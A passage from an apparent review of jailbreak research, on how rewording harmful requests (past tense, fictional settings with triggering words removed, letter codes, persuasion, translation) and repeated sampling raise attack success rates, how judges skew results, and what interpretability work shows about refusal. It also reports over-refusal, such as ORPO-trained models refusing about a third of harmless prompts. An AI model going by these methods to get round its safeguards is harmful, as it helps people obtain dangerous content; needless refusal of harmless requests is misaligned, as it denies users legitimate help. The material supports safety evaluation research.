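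Some test requests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed a large jailbreak comparison that used 160 supposedly forbidden prompts, one of which asked for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for one of the ten prompts about political activities, might break it for seven and would be fine for two. Yet the original study treated an attack success rate above 80% in this category as a striking failure of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

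Harmless items also make the safety gap look smaller. A model that rightly answers them in any wording gets a higher attack success rate on both direct and rephrased requests. If a quarter of a test's items were harmless, a 40-point gap on the harmful ones would appear as 30 points.

### Removing the triggering cues

The opposite problem is that a test's requests can be too obviously harmful. The most frequent phrases in AdvBench and HarmBench include many triggering cues, such as "steal sensitive information" and "without getting caught". Few people trying to hide a harmful aim would write like that. *Intent Laundering* therefore tested what happens when the cues are removed but the aim stays the same.

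The researchers revised eight requests by hand, and GPT-5.1 revised the rest using those as examples. Each revision replaces the triggering cues with neutral or descriptive words and moves the request to a fictional or abstract setting, such as a game world, with stand-ins for real groups and institutions. The details have to stay close enough to the original that an answer would still work in the real world with minor adjustments. Ten models then received the original and revised requests, and GPT-5.1 judged their responses.

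On AdvBench, the mean attack success rate was 3.86% for the original requests and 87.54% for the revised ones. On HarmBench, the rates were 10.55% and 79.10%. The table shows seven of the ten models.

| Model | AdvBench, original | AdvBench, revised | HarmBench, original | HarmBench, revised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0% | 81.2% | 0.5% | 89.0% |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.5% | 87.0% | 4.0% | 70.5% |
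| Kimi K2 | 0.5% | 85.0% | 4.5% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.9% | 82.6% | 11.0% | 78.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 2.4% | 79.7% | 8.5% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 10.1% | 91.8% | 14.0% | 80.5% |
| Grok 4 | 17.9% | 90.8% | 36.0% | 80.0% |

These figures come from the first revision of each request, so extra tries don't explain the increase. The method also raised the mean ASR on StrongREJECT, which wasn't used to design it, from 3.54% to 88.06%. When GPT-5.1 revised the failed requests up to four more times, the ASR reached at least 90% for every model on all three collections.

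If the figures are right, safety training removed at most about 12% of the failures on the revised AdvBench requests, and almost certainly a much larger share on the originals.

The main reason to be careful with this result is that the revisions changed both the wording and the setting. The study has no condition with neutral words in a real-world setting, or with the original words in a fictional one, so it can't separate the effect of removing cues from the effect of adding fiction. The wide gap between blunt and soft wordings for Gemma-4-31B suggests that bland wording can matter a great deal by itself. But models may also find harm harder to recognize in a fictional setting, so the experiment does not establish the paper's claim that triggering cues largely drive refusals, or its suggestion that developers' private tests and training data probably depend on similar cues.

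The scoring also differed between the two sets. A response to an original request counted as a success for the attacker if GPT-5.1 rated it unsafe, while a response to a revised request had to be both unsafe and practical. That extra condition can only lower the ASR on revised requests, and its effect was small because on average at least 98% of the unsafe responses met it. The more serious difference is that, for revised requests, the judge had to work out whether advice about an imaginary world would help someone carry out the original aim in the real one. For example, it rated as extremely unsafe a nine-part plan by Gemini 3 Pro for spreading a false story. The researchers matched each part to a known disinformation tactic, but people could reasonably disagree about how much such a plan adds to published accounts of those tactics.

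GPT-5.1 both rewrote the requests and judged the responses, so if it overestimated how well a revision preserved the original aim, it might make the same mistake when judging the response. To check its judgments, three human experts labelled 100 responses. The judge matched their majority view on safety 90% of the time (95% confidence interval 83% to 95%) and on practicality 94% of the time (89% to 98%). Pairs of experts agreed with each other less often, on 82% of the safety labels and 77% of the practicality labels. These results offer only some reassurance because, as the paper acknowledges, most of the labels fell in one class, and a judge that gave every response the majority label would also have agreed with the experts most of the time.

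Labelbox, where both authors work, sells training and evaluation data, so it could benefit from a finding that free public datasets are inadequate. However, the paper includes its prompts and settings, so anyone can repeat the experiment. Even if a third of the apparent successes on revised AdvBench requests were mistakes, the mean ASR would still be about 58%, compared with less than 4% for the originals.

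### Benchmarks with rewordings built in

A benchmark can include reworded requests from the start. *SORRY-Bench* (Xie, Qi and colleagues, 2024) has 440 requests, ten for each of 44 topics, and 20 reworded versions of each request. Six versions change the writing style, five add a persuasion technique, four encode the text and five translate it. Because every version is based on the same 440 requests, the benchmark measures the safety gap separately for each kind of rewording.

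The next table shows how often three models from 2023 and 2024 complied with the original requests, and by how many percentage points each kind of rewording changed that rate. The last row is the simple average over all 20 versions.

| | GPT-4o | Llama-3 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original requests | 30% | 35% | 67% |
| Phrased as a question | +2 | −1 | −13 |
| Slang | +12 | +9 | −11 |
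| Technical terms | +19 | +10 | +16 |
| Role play | +5 | +8 | +30 |
| Five persuasion techniques | +52 to +65 | +27 to +45 | +5 to +22 |
| Four encodings | −30 to +16 | −35 to −32 | −67 to −65 |
| Malayalam, Tamil and Marathi | −4 to +1 | +22 to +34 | −58 to −28 |
| Average of 20 versions | +17 | +9 | −14 |

GPT-4o's 30% on the original requests is much higher than its 1% on JailbreakBench, partly because the 44 topics include some that many models will discuss, such as legal advice. The changes within each column are more informative than the starting rates.

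Averaging over the versions would make Mistral 7B look 14 points safer on reworded requests than on the originals, even though role play, technical terms and all five persuasion techniques made it comply more often. It would look safer because it mostly couldn't read the encoded requests or follow the three Indian languages, and Xie and colleagues counted nonsense replies as refusals. GPT-4o could read two of the four encodings, and its compliance with requests in those two rose by 12 and 16 points. A model can therefore seem to become less safe only because it has learned to understand more.

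Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, found the same problem in more recent tests. Ministral-8B gave harmful answers to 55% of 100 plainly worded requests, but to only 25% of the rewritten versions, averaged across 16 attacks. In some cases the model failed to parse the rewritten text. To interpret a low attack success rate on elaborate rewordings, researchers need to know whether the model can carry out harmless requests in the same form.

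A fixed list of rewordings also covers only those its creators thought of. None of the 20 versions puts a request in the past tense or in verse, and both have since exposed large gaps. Developers can train on a public list, and a model that then does well on it may still fail on a new kind of rewording.

In *SG-Bench*, Mou, Zhang and Ye (2024) varied the task as well as the wording. They collected 1,442 harmful requests, more than a third of them from AdvBench, and gave each one to the models both directly and with six jailbreak techniques. They also turned each request into two recognition tests. In one, the model chooses the better of a harmful and a harmless response. In the other, it decides whether a response is safe.

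Most of the 13 models did worse on these recognition tests than when they answered the requests directly. So a model can refuse a request without reliably recognising which answer to it would be harmful. This is useful for diagnosis, because a developer would fix poor recognition differently from a weak tendency to refuse. But a wrong choice in a multiple-choice test harms nobody and may reflect trouble with the format, so it shouldn't count towards a safety gap. Mou and colleagues also found that giving the model a role in its system prompt helped it resist jailbreaks, while adding a few worked examples of ordinary tasks could make harmful answers more likely.

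### The number of tries

If every try has the same chance p of success and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of n tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, use this formula to show how quickly small risks add up. If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 90 tries succeeds is about 60%. They also warn that the formula may not hold when some requests are harder than others.

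One past-tense version per request succeeded against GPT-4o 57% of the time. If every request had an independent 57% chance of success on each try, the success rate with 20 versions would be 1 − 0.43²⁰, or more than 99.9999%. It was actually 88%, so failures must cluster by request. For example, if 88 of the 100 requests had a 65% chance of success on each try and the other 12 had none, the success rate would be about 57% with one try and 88% with 20. The real chances were probably more varied.

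The number of tries per request also affects the size of the safety gap, even when direct and rephrased requests get the same number. Suppose a model answers any direct request 0.1% of the time and any rephrased one 2% of the time, with independent tries.

| Tries per request | ASR, direct | ASR, rephrased | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 2.0% | 2 points |
| 20 | 2.0% | 33.2% | 31 points |
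| 100 | 9.5% | 86.7% | 77 points |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | 100.0% | 37 points |
| 5,000 | 99.3% | 100.0% | 1 point |

A researcher who tries each request once might conclude that wording makes almost no difference to this model's safety. With 100 tries, wording seems to make a very large difference, and with 5,000 the gap between direct and rephrased requests nearly vanishes again. A gap measured at one number of tries therefore can't describe the risk from both ordinary users and persistent attackers.

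Comparisons between attacks are less reliable when the attacks get different numbers of tries. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study that reported an attack success rate of 89% for its own method against Llama 2 13B and 31% for an older one. The new method sampled 392 responses for each request and kept the most harmful one, while the older method got only one response per request. With 392 tries, a method with a 1% chance of success per response would succeed at least once about 98% of the time.

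They then tested how often repeating a prompt without rewording it would produce a harmful response. For each of the 160 prompts from the jailbreak comparison, they sampled 50 responses from Llama 2 7B at a very high temperature, which makes the model's word choices more random. At least one response was harmful for 83% of the prompts. The original study had reported 31% for a single try and 88% for the strongest of its 17 jailbreaks, although it used a different judge. Nguyen and colleagues found a similar effect at an ordinary temperature. Llama 2 7B answered none of 50 AdvBench requests on one try, but answered 50% of them at least once in 100 tries, according to the strictest of three judges.

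Some of the apparent effect of a jailbreak on these older models may come from asking repeatedly. This seems much less true of GPT-4o, which still refused nearly all of JailbreakBench's requests when Addepalli and colleagues repeated them. The only way to know for a particular model is to try the unchanged requests as many times as the reworded ones.

The number of responses an attack is allowed can also change which rewording looks most dangerous. Nguyen and colleagues tested two attacks on the model Vicuna-7B. An attack that repeatedly rephrased the request succeeded 64% of the time with up to 25 responses, while a science-fiction template succeeded 32% of the time with one response. When both attacks had up to five responses, the template succeeded 66% of the time and rephrasing 16%. The second test also cut the number of separate searches for a good rephrasing from five to one, so the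 number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

### What the judge sees and how it decides

Every judge makes mistakes, and they affect a safety gap in a predictable way. Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the expected result with one try per request:

measured ASR = detection rate × true ASR + false alarm rate × (1 − true ASR)

The detection rate is the share of harmful responses that the judge labels harmful, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless responses that it labels harmful. If both rates are the same for direct and rephrased requests, the judge's errors usually shrink the measured gap between the two kinds of request but can't create one. If either rate differs between them, the errors can produce a gap even when there is no real difference.

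Suppose a model's true ASR is 10% on both direct and past-tense requests, and the judge catches 90% of harmful responses to either. The judge wrongly labels 2% of flat refusals of direct requests as harmful, but 20% of harmless history lessons given in response to past-tense requests. The measured ASR will be about 11% on direct requests and 27% on past-tense ones, a 16-point gap due entirely to the judge's errors. A judge that often misses harmful content in unusual forms, such as verse, would instead hide part of a real gap.

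A judge that is equally accurate on two systems can still make one look less safe than the other. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both have a true attack success rate (ASR) of 50%, and the judge correctly labels 80% of each system's responses. It raises more false alarms on the first system and misses more harmful responses on the second, so their measured ASRs are 60% and 46%. Studies of rewording would therefore need to report the judge's error rates separately for direct and reworded requests.

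Human labels suggest that reworded requests are the harder case. Xie and colleagues labelled 7,040 responses by hand, half of them to reworded requests. Some responses only repeated the request in another language, and others contained a list that looked like help but didn't answer the question. After correcting for chance, a judge's agreement with the human labels was 37% for a search for stock refusal phrases, 79% for GPT-4o and 81% for a small Mistral model they had trained on some of the labels.

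A simple judge can greatly overstate how often translated requests succeed as attacks. Nguyen and colleagues put 50 requests to three models in four less widely used languages. A phrase search gave an average attack success rate (ASR) of 96.0%, while a language model that followed StrongREJECT's scoring instructions gave 2.7%. They read the selected responses from one model and found that 31 of the 50 only translated the request back into English.

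A language-model judge's results can also depend on how its instructions are worded. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, had Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge six models' responses to HarmBench's 400 text requests, using 12 versions of the judge's instructions. Although all 12 defined harm the same way, DeepSeek V3's ASR ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%, a difference of 24.2 points. Changing only the surface phrasing, while keeping the structure and the description of the judge's role the same, shifted it by up to 20.1 points. GPT-4.1's ASR, however, varied by at most 2.1 points.

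Most of this variation came from copyright requests, whose ASR varied by 39.6 points across the 12 versions. No other category varied by more than 5.4. It is often unclear whether a paraphrase of a protected text counts as harmful, and the judge's instructions can settle such borderline cases either way. Zhang had no human labels, so the study doesn't show which version was right. It does suggest that the wording of the judge's instructions matters little for requests about weapons or malware but a lot where the harm is debatable. Rewordings that draw out vague or historical answers probably produce more of these debatable cases than direct requests do.

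The copyright requests also show how the mix of topics affects an average. They make up a quarter of HarmBench's text requests, but by Zhang's category averages they produced nearly half of the responses judged harmful, so a developer worried about weapons would learn little from the overall ASR. Averages can also hide differences between victims, as MiJaBench showed for hateful requests about different groups.

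The largest judging effect comes from what the judge reads. Hong and colleagues took about 400 responses by Qwen3-8B to an attack that disguises a request as a description of a role. They had the HarmBench judge assess each response twice, once with the original harmful request and once with the full adversarial prompt. With the original request, the attack success rate was between 3% and 18%, depending on which model had written the attack. With the adversarial prompt, it was between 83% and 94%, a difference of 71 to 87 points for the same responses. When GPT-4.1 mini judged the responses without seeing either prompt, the rate was between 27% and 61%.

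Hong and colleagues suggest that each version of the HarmBench judge may fail differently. A judge given the adversarial prompt may base its verdict on harmful language in that prompt rather than on the response. A judge given the original request may miss a harmful response because the response answers a disguised version of that request. Without human labels, they couldn't measure how often either error occurred. The result comes from one attack on one small model, and the effect is probably weaker for a simple rewording, which stays much closer to the original request.

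The main studies of rephrasing gave their judges different information, which is a reason not to compare results across them. Andriushchenko and Flammarion judged responses against the original request, Addepalli and colleagues judged them against the reworded question, and Xu and colleagues didn't show the judge any request. Their attack success rates for GPT-4o could differ for this reason alone. Comparisons within each study are safer if the judge is about equally accurate on the direct and reworded versions.

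### What each design can reveal

The most informative way to measure the effect of wording is to test direct and reworded requests with the same seed prompts, number of tries and judge, and to report each kind of rewording separately. Few large tests do all of this. MLCommons gives each system one result for ordinary requests and another for jailbreaks. This shows that a gap exists, but not which jailbreaks caused it, because the jailbreak result combines several kinds. OpenAI's tests with difficult conversations from real use can track progress between models, but they can't isolate the effect of wording without matching plain requests.

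| Design | What it can reveal | What it can miss or distort |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests, one try | Whether a model refuses openly stated harm | Any weakness to rewording |
| Direct requests, many tries | Whether asking again is enough to get a harmful answer | How often one try succeeds |
| Fixed list of rewordings of the same requests | The safety gap for each rewording on the list | Rewordings not on the list; a failure to understand can look like safety |
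| Requests without triggering cues, in fictional settings | Whether refusals survive without obvious signs of harm | Whether the new words or the new setting made the difference |
| Many rewordings per request, counting any success | What a persistent attacker can get | The risk from a single request; the gap, if direct requests get fewer tries |
| Recognition tests | Whether a model can identify a harmful response | Whether it would write one |
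| Difficult conversations from real use | Progress from one model to the next on hard cases | The effect of wording, without matching plain requests |
| Harmless requests on the same topics | Whether low ASRs come from refusing too much | Harmful answers |
| Matched direct and reworded requests, before and after preference training | How much of the protection carries over to the new wording | Rewordings outside the test; finished models with no earlier copy to compare |

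## Why safety can depend on wording

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why a model that refuses direct harmful requests may comply with reworded ones. Its refusals may depend on surface cues, such as alarming words, rather than on the harm itself. It may be able to give a safe answer but rarely do so, or it may be able to process wordings that its safety training never covered. It may also detect the harm and still not refuse. More than one of these explanations could apply to the same model.

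### Refusing without working out why

If a model refuses because it associates certain words or sentence patterns with refusals, damaging its ability to reason should leave those refusals intact. Hu, Datla and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment-Weighted DPO* by disabling some of the model's attention heads, small components in every layer that carry information from one word of the text to another.

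To choose which heads to disable, they used linear probes. A linear probe is a simple classifier that reads the numbers inside a model and computes

p = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of numbers that one head produces, w and b are values fitted to labelled examples, and σ is the logistic function from the DPO loss. If p is above 0.5, the probe assigns the text to one class, and otherwise to the other. One set of probes learned to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and another learned to separate right from wrong answers to common-sense questions. Fitting a probe doesn't change the language model.

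The harm probes were almost 100% accurate in every layer. The reasoning probes did no better than guessing in the first 11 layers and passed 60% only in later ones. Hu and colleagues then disabled the 10% of heads in the first 11 layers whose reasoning probes had scored highest. The reasoning probes' accuracy fell to about 50% throughout the model, while the harm probes' accuracy stayed close to 100%.

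Probe accuracy is weaker evidence than refusal behaviour, because a probe can find information that the model never uses. A probe could also succeed here without detecting harm, by separating commands from search queries. The harmful requests came from safety collections such as AdvBench, and the harmless ones from Natural Questions, a set of questions people typed into a search engine.

Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, shows how much a probe can depend on phrasing. A probe trained on AdvBench gave AdvBench requests an average harm score of 0.97, but gave differently phrased unsafe requests only 0.49. It gave alarming but harmless requests 0.21, so it was detecting more than alarming words. Training it on more varied harmful requests made it more sensitive, but raised its false alarm rate on the alarming but harmless requests from 12% to 64%.

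The appendix to *Alignment-Weighted DPO* reports how the models answered the common-sense questions and responded to the harmful requests before and after the researchers disabled the heads. A safety classifier, Llama Guard 3, judged the responses.

| Model | Correct answers, before | Correct answers, after | Safe responses, before | Safe responses, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 41.4% | 23.8% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
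| Llama 2 13B | 48.7% | 33.4% | 99.6% | 100.0% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 51.3% | 32.8% | 97.0% | 98.2% |

Each question had five options, so Llama 2 7B ended up close to guessing, yet its responses to harmful requests were as safe as before. This is good evidence that these models can refuse direct requests without the disabled heads, although the judge could have counted incoherent text from a damaged model as safe. It is weak evidence about reworded requests, because the researchers used only the prompts from the probing experiment. Recognizing a disguised request for malware may take much more reasoning than recognizing an open one, which takes little. A more decisive experiment would disable the same heads and compare refusals of direct and reworded versions of each request.

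Researchers can also test for surface cues by changing the alarming words and the harm independently. When Kwon did this with small models, they still refused 100% of harmful requests without the alarming words. Alarming words caused some refusals of harmless requests, but harm had a larger effect on refusals. *Intent Laundering* found the opposite on much larger models, but it also moved the requests into fictional settings. Models may therefore rely on the setting, the tense and the form of the sentence as well as individual words.

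### What the answer would deliver

Other evidence suggests that models respond to more than a request's topic. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) mainly studied a persuasion technique in which someone makes a large request, is refused, and then makes a smaller one. The technique worked on some models and backfired on others. A follow-up experiment changed what the user asked for.

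Jordan collected 7,664 prompts from ten public test sets and looked for ones that a model refused on some tries but answered on others. Most of these asked for something usable, such as instructions, a script or a message to send. For 265 of these cases, Jordan obtained a rewritten prompt that asked for an explanation of the same topic instead. The models answered 263 of the 265 rewritten prompts on all four tries. Because the models had sometimes answered the original prompts too, Jordan estimates that about 29 would have been answered on every try by chance if rewriting had made no difference.

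A model that refused whenever a dangerous topic came up should also have refused many of the requests for explanations, so the result counts against the simplest version of the surface-cue explanation. But the rewriting changed the words along with the deliverable, and a model that had learned to treat "write" or "give me steps" as warning signs could have produced the same result. Jordan acknowledges that the study still needs a control in which paraphrases ask for the same deliverable. The experiment also left out the openly harmful test sets and used only prompts near the border between refusal and compliance, where a small change is most likely to matter.

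Some safety gaps might arise because a model responds to the kind of answer a user seems to want. A past-tense question appears to be only about history, so the model might give a sensible historical answer without checking whether it contains usable instructions.

### Safe answers that the model rarely gives

A model might fail on a reworded request because it doesn't know that the request is harmful, or because it doesn't use what it knows. In *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish these causes with best-of-N sampling, in which the model writes N answers to the same request, with some randomness, and only the best one counts. Extra answers should help little if the model lacks the knowledge, but if it has the knowledge and uses it unreliably, safe answers should appear as N grows.

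The researchers used SFT to teach the base model Llama-3.1-8B to refuse. The smaller of their two datasets had 800 harmful requests with refusals and 2,500 helpful examples, and the larger had 5,000 and 30,000. They then tested direct requests and four kinds of shifted request: jailbreak templates from the internet, prompts that imitate a cipher, past-tense questions and persuasion.

When the model gave only its most likely answer, it was mostly safe on direct requests, even after training on the smaller dataset, but it did poorly on all four kinds of shifted request. Using the best of 128 answers reduced the attack success rate on shifted requests by an average of 60%, and brought it below 10% for jailbreak templates and cipher prompts. Training on the larger dataset improved the results further, especially for past-tense and persuasion requests.

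Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has enough knowledge about safety but that refusal training doesn't reliably bring it out. The model could produce safe answers to many of the requests it failed on, but best-of-N is a very lenient test. Even if each answer had only a 1% chance of being safe, independently of the others, at least one of the 128 would be safe 72% of the time. A model that refused 1% of the time at random, whatever the request, would therefore appear to recognize most harmful requests as harmful. A good control would be to sample 128 answers to harmless requests in the same styles. If refusals were just as common there, they would not be evidence of knowledge about harm.

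Preference training can make rare safe answers more common, but only if its effect carries over to the new wording. Wang and colleagues use a standard result about learning to explain why safety training might not carry over:

error on new requests ≤ error on training requests + distance + constant

The distance is measured between the model's internal representations of the training requests and those of the new ones. In plots of these representations, direct harmful requests formed a cluster well away from helpful requests, while the jailbreaks were mixed in with the helpful ones. This is close to Im and Li's argument that training on one prompt affects another in proportion to how similarly the model represents them. The plots are only suggestive, because they reduce thousands of dimensions to a few. The formula gives only an upper bound on the error, so a large distance makes failures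 possible but doesn't guarantee them.

### Abilities that reach further than safety training

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposes that safety-trained models fail partly because of mismatched generalisation. Pretraining covers a much wider range of text than safety training does, so a model may understand and answer requests in forms it never learned to refuse. If so, changing the form of a request should reduce the model's safety more than its ability to answer.

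Li, Sovrano and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LLM Alignment–Utility Asymmetry under Semantic-Preserving Transformations* using artificial codes, mainly one that replaces each letter according to a fixed rule. The code preserves the whole message but looks unlike ordinary text. At first, Llama-3-8B scored zero on coded tasks and gave no harmful answers to coded requests. The researchers then fine-tuned it on coded examples until it could work in the code, and compared its performance on plain and coded versions of the same test items, decoding the answers before scoring them.

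They also varied how much harmful material the model saw in the code, measured by ρ, the share of the fine-tuning examples that were harmful. At ρ = 0, the model learned the code entirely from harmless examples. Each cell below gives the result for plain text, then for coded text.

| ρ | General knowledge | Science questions | School mathematics | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.3% → 41.7% | 69.7% → 72.7% | 67.0% → 64.3% | 1.7% → 40.3% |
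| 0.05 | 40.0% → 37.3% | 61.7% → 71.7% | 64.7% → 61.7% | 2.0% → 61.3% |
| 0.1 | 35.0% → 37.0% | 57.3% → 72.3% | 63.3% → 64.3% | 3.7% → 67.7% |
| 0.2 | 39.3% → 37.3% | 61.3% → 69.7% | 65.7% → 60.0% | 5.3% → 79.7% |

The first row is the most informative. Ability changed by no more than three points between plain and coded text, but harmful answers rose by almost 39 points, even though the model had seen no harmful examples in coded text. The further increase at higher values of ρ is less surprising, because the fine-tuning data then included harmful examples.

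Li and colleagues found similar gaps in commercial models. Gemini 3 Flash learned the code from examples in its prompt, without fine-tuning. Its rate of harmful answers rose from 2.3% to 43.0%, while its ability scores changed by at most 7.3 points. Claude 4 Sonnet's rate rose from 0% to 12%. The pattern did not hold for every model. Qwen2.5-7B lost 70 points on coded mathematics, so its abilities did not carry over reliably either. Mistral 7B, after fine-tuning, answered about 80% of harmful requests even in plain text, which left little room for an increase.

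These results support mismatched generalisation, but there may be another explanation. At ρ = 0, fine-tuning repeatedly trained the model to respond helpfully to coded text. The model may have learned to comply with anything in the code, and its original safety training might have carried over better without this fine-tuning. Including some coded refusals in the fine-tuning data would test this. The examples in Gemini's prompt could have had a similar effect.

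Letter codes also differ greatly from ordinary rewording. Models have seen plenty of slang, verse and past-tense questions in training, and Li and colleagues limit their conclusions mainly to the artificial codes. But if the smallest GPT-5 model understood the poems less well, mismatched generalisation would explain why it was the safest on requests written in verse.

### Recognizing harm and refusing it

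A model may also understand a reworded request, register that it is harmful and answer anyway. Researchers look for this by examining the numbers that represent the text inside the model. These numbers define a point in a space with thousands of dimensions, and some directions in that space correspond to properties of the text. A common way to find such a direction is to subtract one average from another:

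direction = average over harmful requests − average over harmless requests

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, found that removing one such direction from a chat model's activity stopped most of its refusals of harmful requests in JailbreakBench. Adding the direction made models refuse harmless requests. But chat models refuse most harmful requests and answer most harmless ones, so subtracting their average activity on one set from that on the other doesn't show whether the resulting direction represents harm or refusal.

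In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao and colleagues (2025) distinguished the two by studying harmful requests that a model had answered and harmless ones it had refused. At the last word of the request, the model's internal states grouped by whether the request was harmful. At the end of the full prompt, after the markers that separate the request from the reply, these states grouped by whether the model would refuse.

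Pushing the model along either direction could make it refuse a harmless request. To tell the effects apart, Zhao and colleagues asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm. Pushing it along the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly", while pushing it along the refusal direction generally left the answer as "No". A reader of their online summary objected that answering "No" isn't a refusal here, so the refusal direction might only encourage negative words. The researchers accepted that its effect may be shallow in this way. This makes it less clear what the refusal direction represents, but the harmfulness direction still had a separate effect.

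For some jailbreaks, the refusal signal was weak but the harmfulness signal remained strong. A detector built from the harmfulness signal inside a Qwen2 model correctly classified 75% of harmful requests that used persuasion, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. The model therefore contained information about the harm that its refusals did not fully reflect.

Other experiments also separate recognizing harm from refusing. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) studied a multilingual model and found that its harm directions were almost the same across languages, with similarities of about 0.90 to 0.95 on a scale where 1 means identical. When the model refused, the change in its activity was largest in later layers and had a similarity of at most 0.10 to the harm direction. A model could therefore detect harm about equally well in several languages but refuse unevenly. In *Knowing without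 Acting* (2026), even a very strong boost to harm recognition produced no extra refusals when the components that carry out refusal were inactive.

A model can also fail to recognize that a request is harmful. *HARC* (2026) reports that jailbreaks suppress both the harmfulness and refusal directions before the model begins its answer. In the tests of indirect requests, gpt-oss-20b often missed the harm, while GPT-5.4 often seemed to recognize a risk but still answered unsafely.

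*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) investigated which information refusal depends on by copying parts of a model's internal activity from one request to a matched one and measuring how much the response changed. In OLMo-3-7B, copying more of the information that represents moral content changed the model's moral judgments more. The effect on refusal stopped growing once it matched the effect of copying a single direction that represents harm, and about three quarters of what drove refusal lay outside the moral information.

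OLMo's developers publish copies of the model from each stage of training, so Reblitz-Richardson could also see when these features appeared. The moral information formed during pretraining, shifted once during SFT and stayed in place through preference training. The finished model's refusal direction had a similarity of only 0.155 to its closest counterpart in the base model. Later training seems to have built most of the refusal mechanism and connected it to a small part of what the model already represented. A rewording that weakened the harm signal could prevent a refusal, even if the model could still judge the aim to be wrong.

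This causal result comes from one model and 42 pairs of requests. The study did not test whether rewordings weaken the signal in this way. In Llama-3.1-8B, refusal depended on broader moral content. Comparing the two models' safety gaps on the same rewordings would show whether a broader basis for refusal gives better protection.

### How the training method shapes refusal

Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three base models with different methods and examined the refusal mechanism that each method produced. The methods were ordinary SFT, SFT on examples that explain why a request is safe or harmful, and odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO). Like DPO, ORPO trains on chosen and rejected responses, but it needs no reference model.

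The table gives the ASR on 2,000 adversarial prompts from the WildJailbreak collection, followed by over-refusal on XSTest's harmless prompts.

| Model | Before training | SFT | SFT with reasoning | ORPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 55.5% / 6.0% | 47.8% / 59.6% | 45.3% / 42.8% | 21.8% / 34.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 59.1% / 0.4% | 44.2% / 36.0% | 38.6% / 0.8% | 3.4% / 31.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 51.2% / 17.2% | 35.3% / 62.4% | 36.6% / 24.0% | 18.8% / 32.0% |

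ORPO removed 61% to 94% of the failures on these disguised requests, while ordinary SFT removed 14% to 31%. ORPO also caused less over-refusal than ordinary SFT, though every model trained with it still refused about a third of the harmless prompts. Preference training can give considerable protection against disguised requests, but the preference loss may not account for the whole difference, because the two methods used different data. SFT used 20,000 examples, and ORPO used 11,179 prompts, each with a safe and a harmful answer. The researchers also did not report matching results for plain versions of the WildJailbreak prompts, which would show whether ORPO protected equally well against both.

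Nguyen and colleagues used activation patching to find the parts of each model responsible for refusal. They copied the activity of one component between runs on harmful and harmless prompts and measured the effect on refusal. If a few components account for most of the effect, refusal is concentrated in them, and disrupting them might be enough to stop the model from refusing.

In Llama, after SFT, one attention head had a dominant effect, and it suppressed refusal. After SFT with reasoning, a single feed-forward block (the part of a layer that processes each word position separately) had the largest effect. After ORPO, the effect was spread over many feed-forward blocks. The attack success rate (ASR) fell in the same order, from SFT to SFT with reasoning to ORPO. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that relying on attention heads makes a model more vulnerable to role-play and similar attacks.

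The results for Gemma don't fit that explanation well. Both SFT and ORPO spread refusal fairly evenly across its components, yet the ASR was 44.2% after SFT and 3.4% after ORPO. Concentration alone therefore can't explain how reliably a model refuses reworded requests. The measurements are also somewhat noisy, since 18 of the 256 harmless prompts in the analysis switched from refusal to compliance between two runs of the same Gemma model.

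### The same training, different weaknesses

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the training data alone determines which wordings defeat a model. If it does, models trained on the same data should fail on the same prompts. The study used 150 small models. Their base models came from 25 mixtures of pretraining data, with three runs per mixture that differed only in the random starting weights and the order of the data. Two copies of each base model then went through the same SFT, which included safety examples, and the same DPO, with the examples ordered differently for each copy.

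Each model responded 20 times to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts. The researchers recorded how often it failed to refuse each prompt and calculated how closely these rates agreed between models, after correcting for sampling noise.

| What differed between the two models | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Only the order of the SFT and DPO examples | 0.984 |
| The pretraining run, with the same data | 0.811 |
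| The pretraining run and the data mixture | 0.779 |

Repeating the safety training in a different order hardly changed which prompts worked. Repeating pretraining on the same data had a noticeable effect, and changing the data as well added only a little to it. However, the data mixture accounted for about half of the variation between models in how often they failed overall.

This pattern fits the argument that the effect of preference training on new wordings depends on representations the model already has. Chance events in pretraining may lead one model to represent a disguised request much like a direct one, and another to represent it differently. The same safety training would then protect the first model better on that request. But Chang and colleagues measured only refusals, so they can't confirm that differences in representation cause the pattern.

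Chance plays a limited role, since a correlation of 0.811 is still high. On the 10% of prompts that most often defeated one model, a model trained on the same data in another run failed only about 7% less often, so much of what makes a wording effective is common to all these models. But the best template varied more. Of 91 jailbreak templates, the one that worked best on a model was still the best in 67% of comparisons after new safety training alone, but in only 27% after a new pretraining run. These models had only about a billion parameters and the prompts were jailbreaks, so the figures may differ for large commercial models and everyday rewordings.

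## Changes to the training data and objective, and their costs

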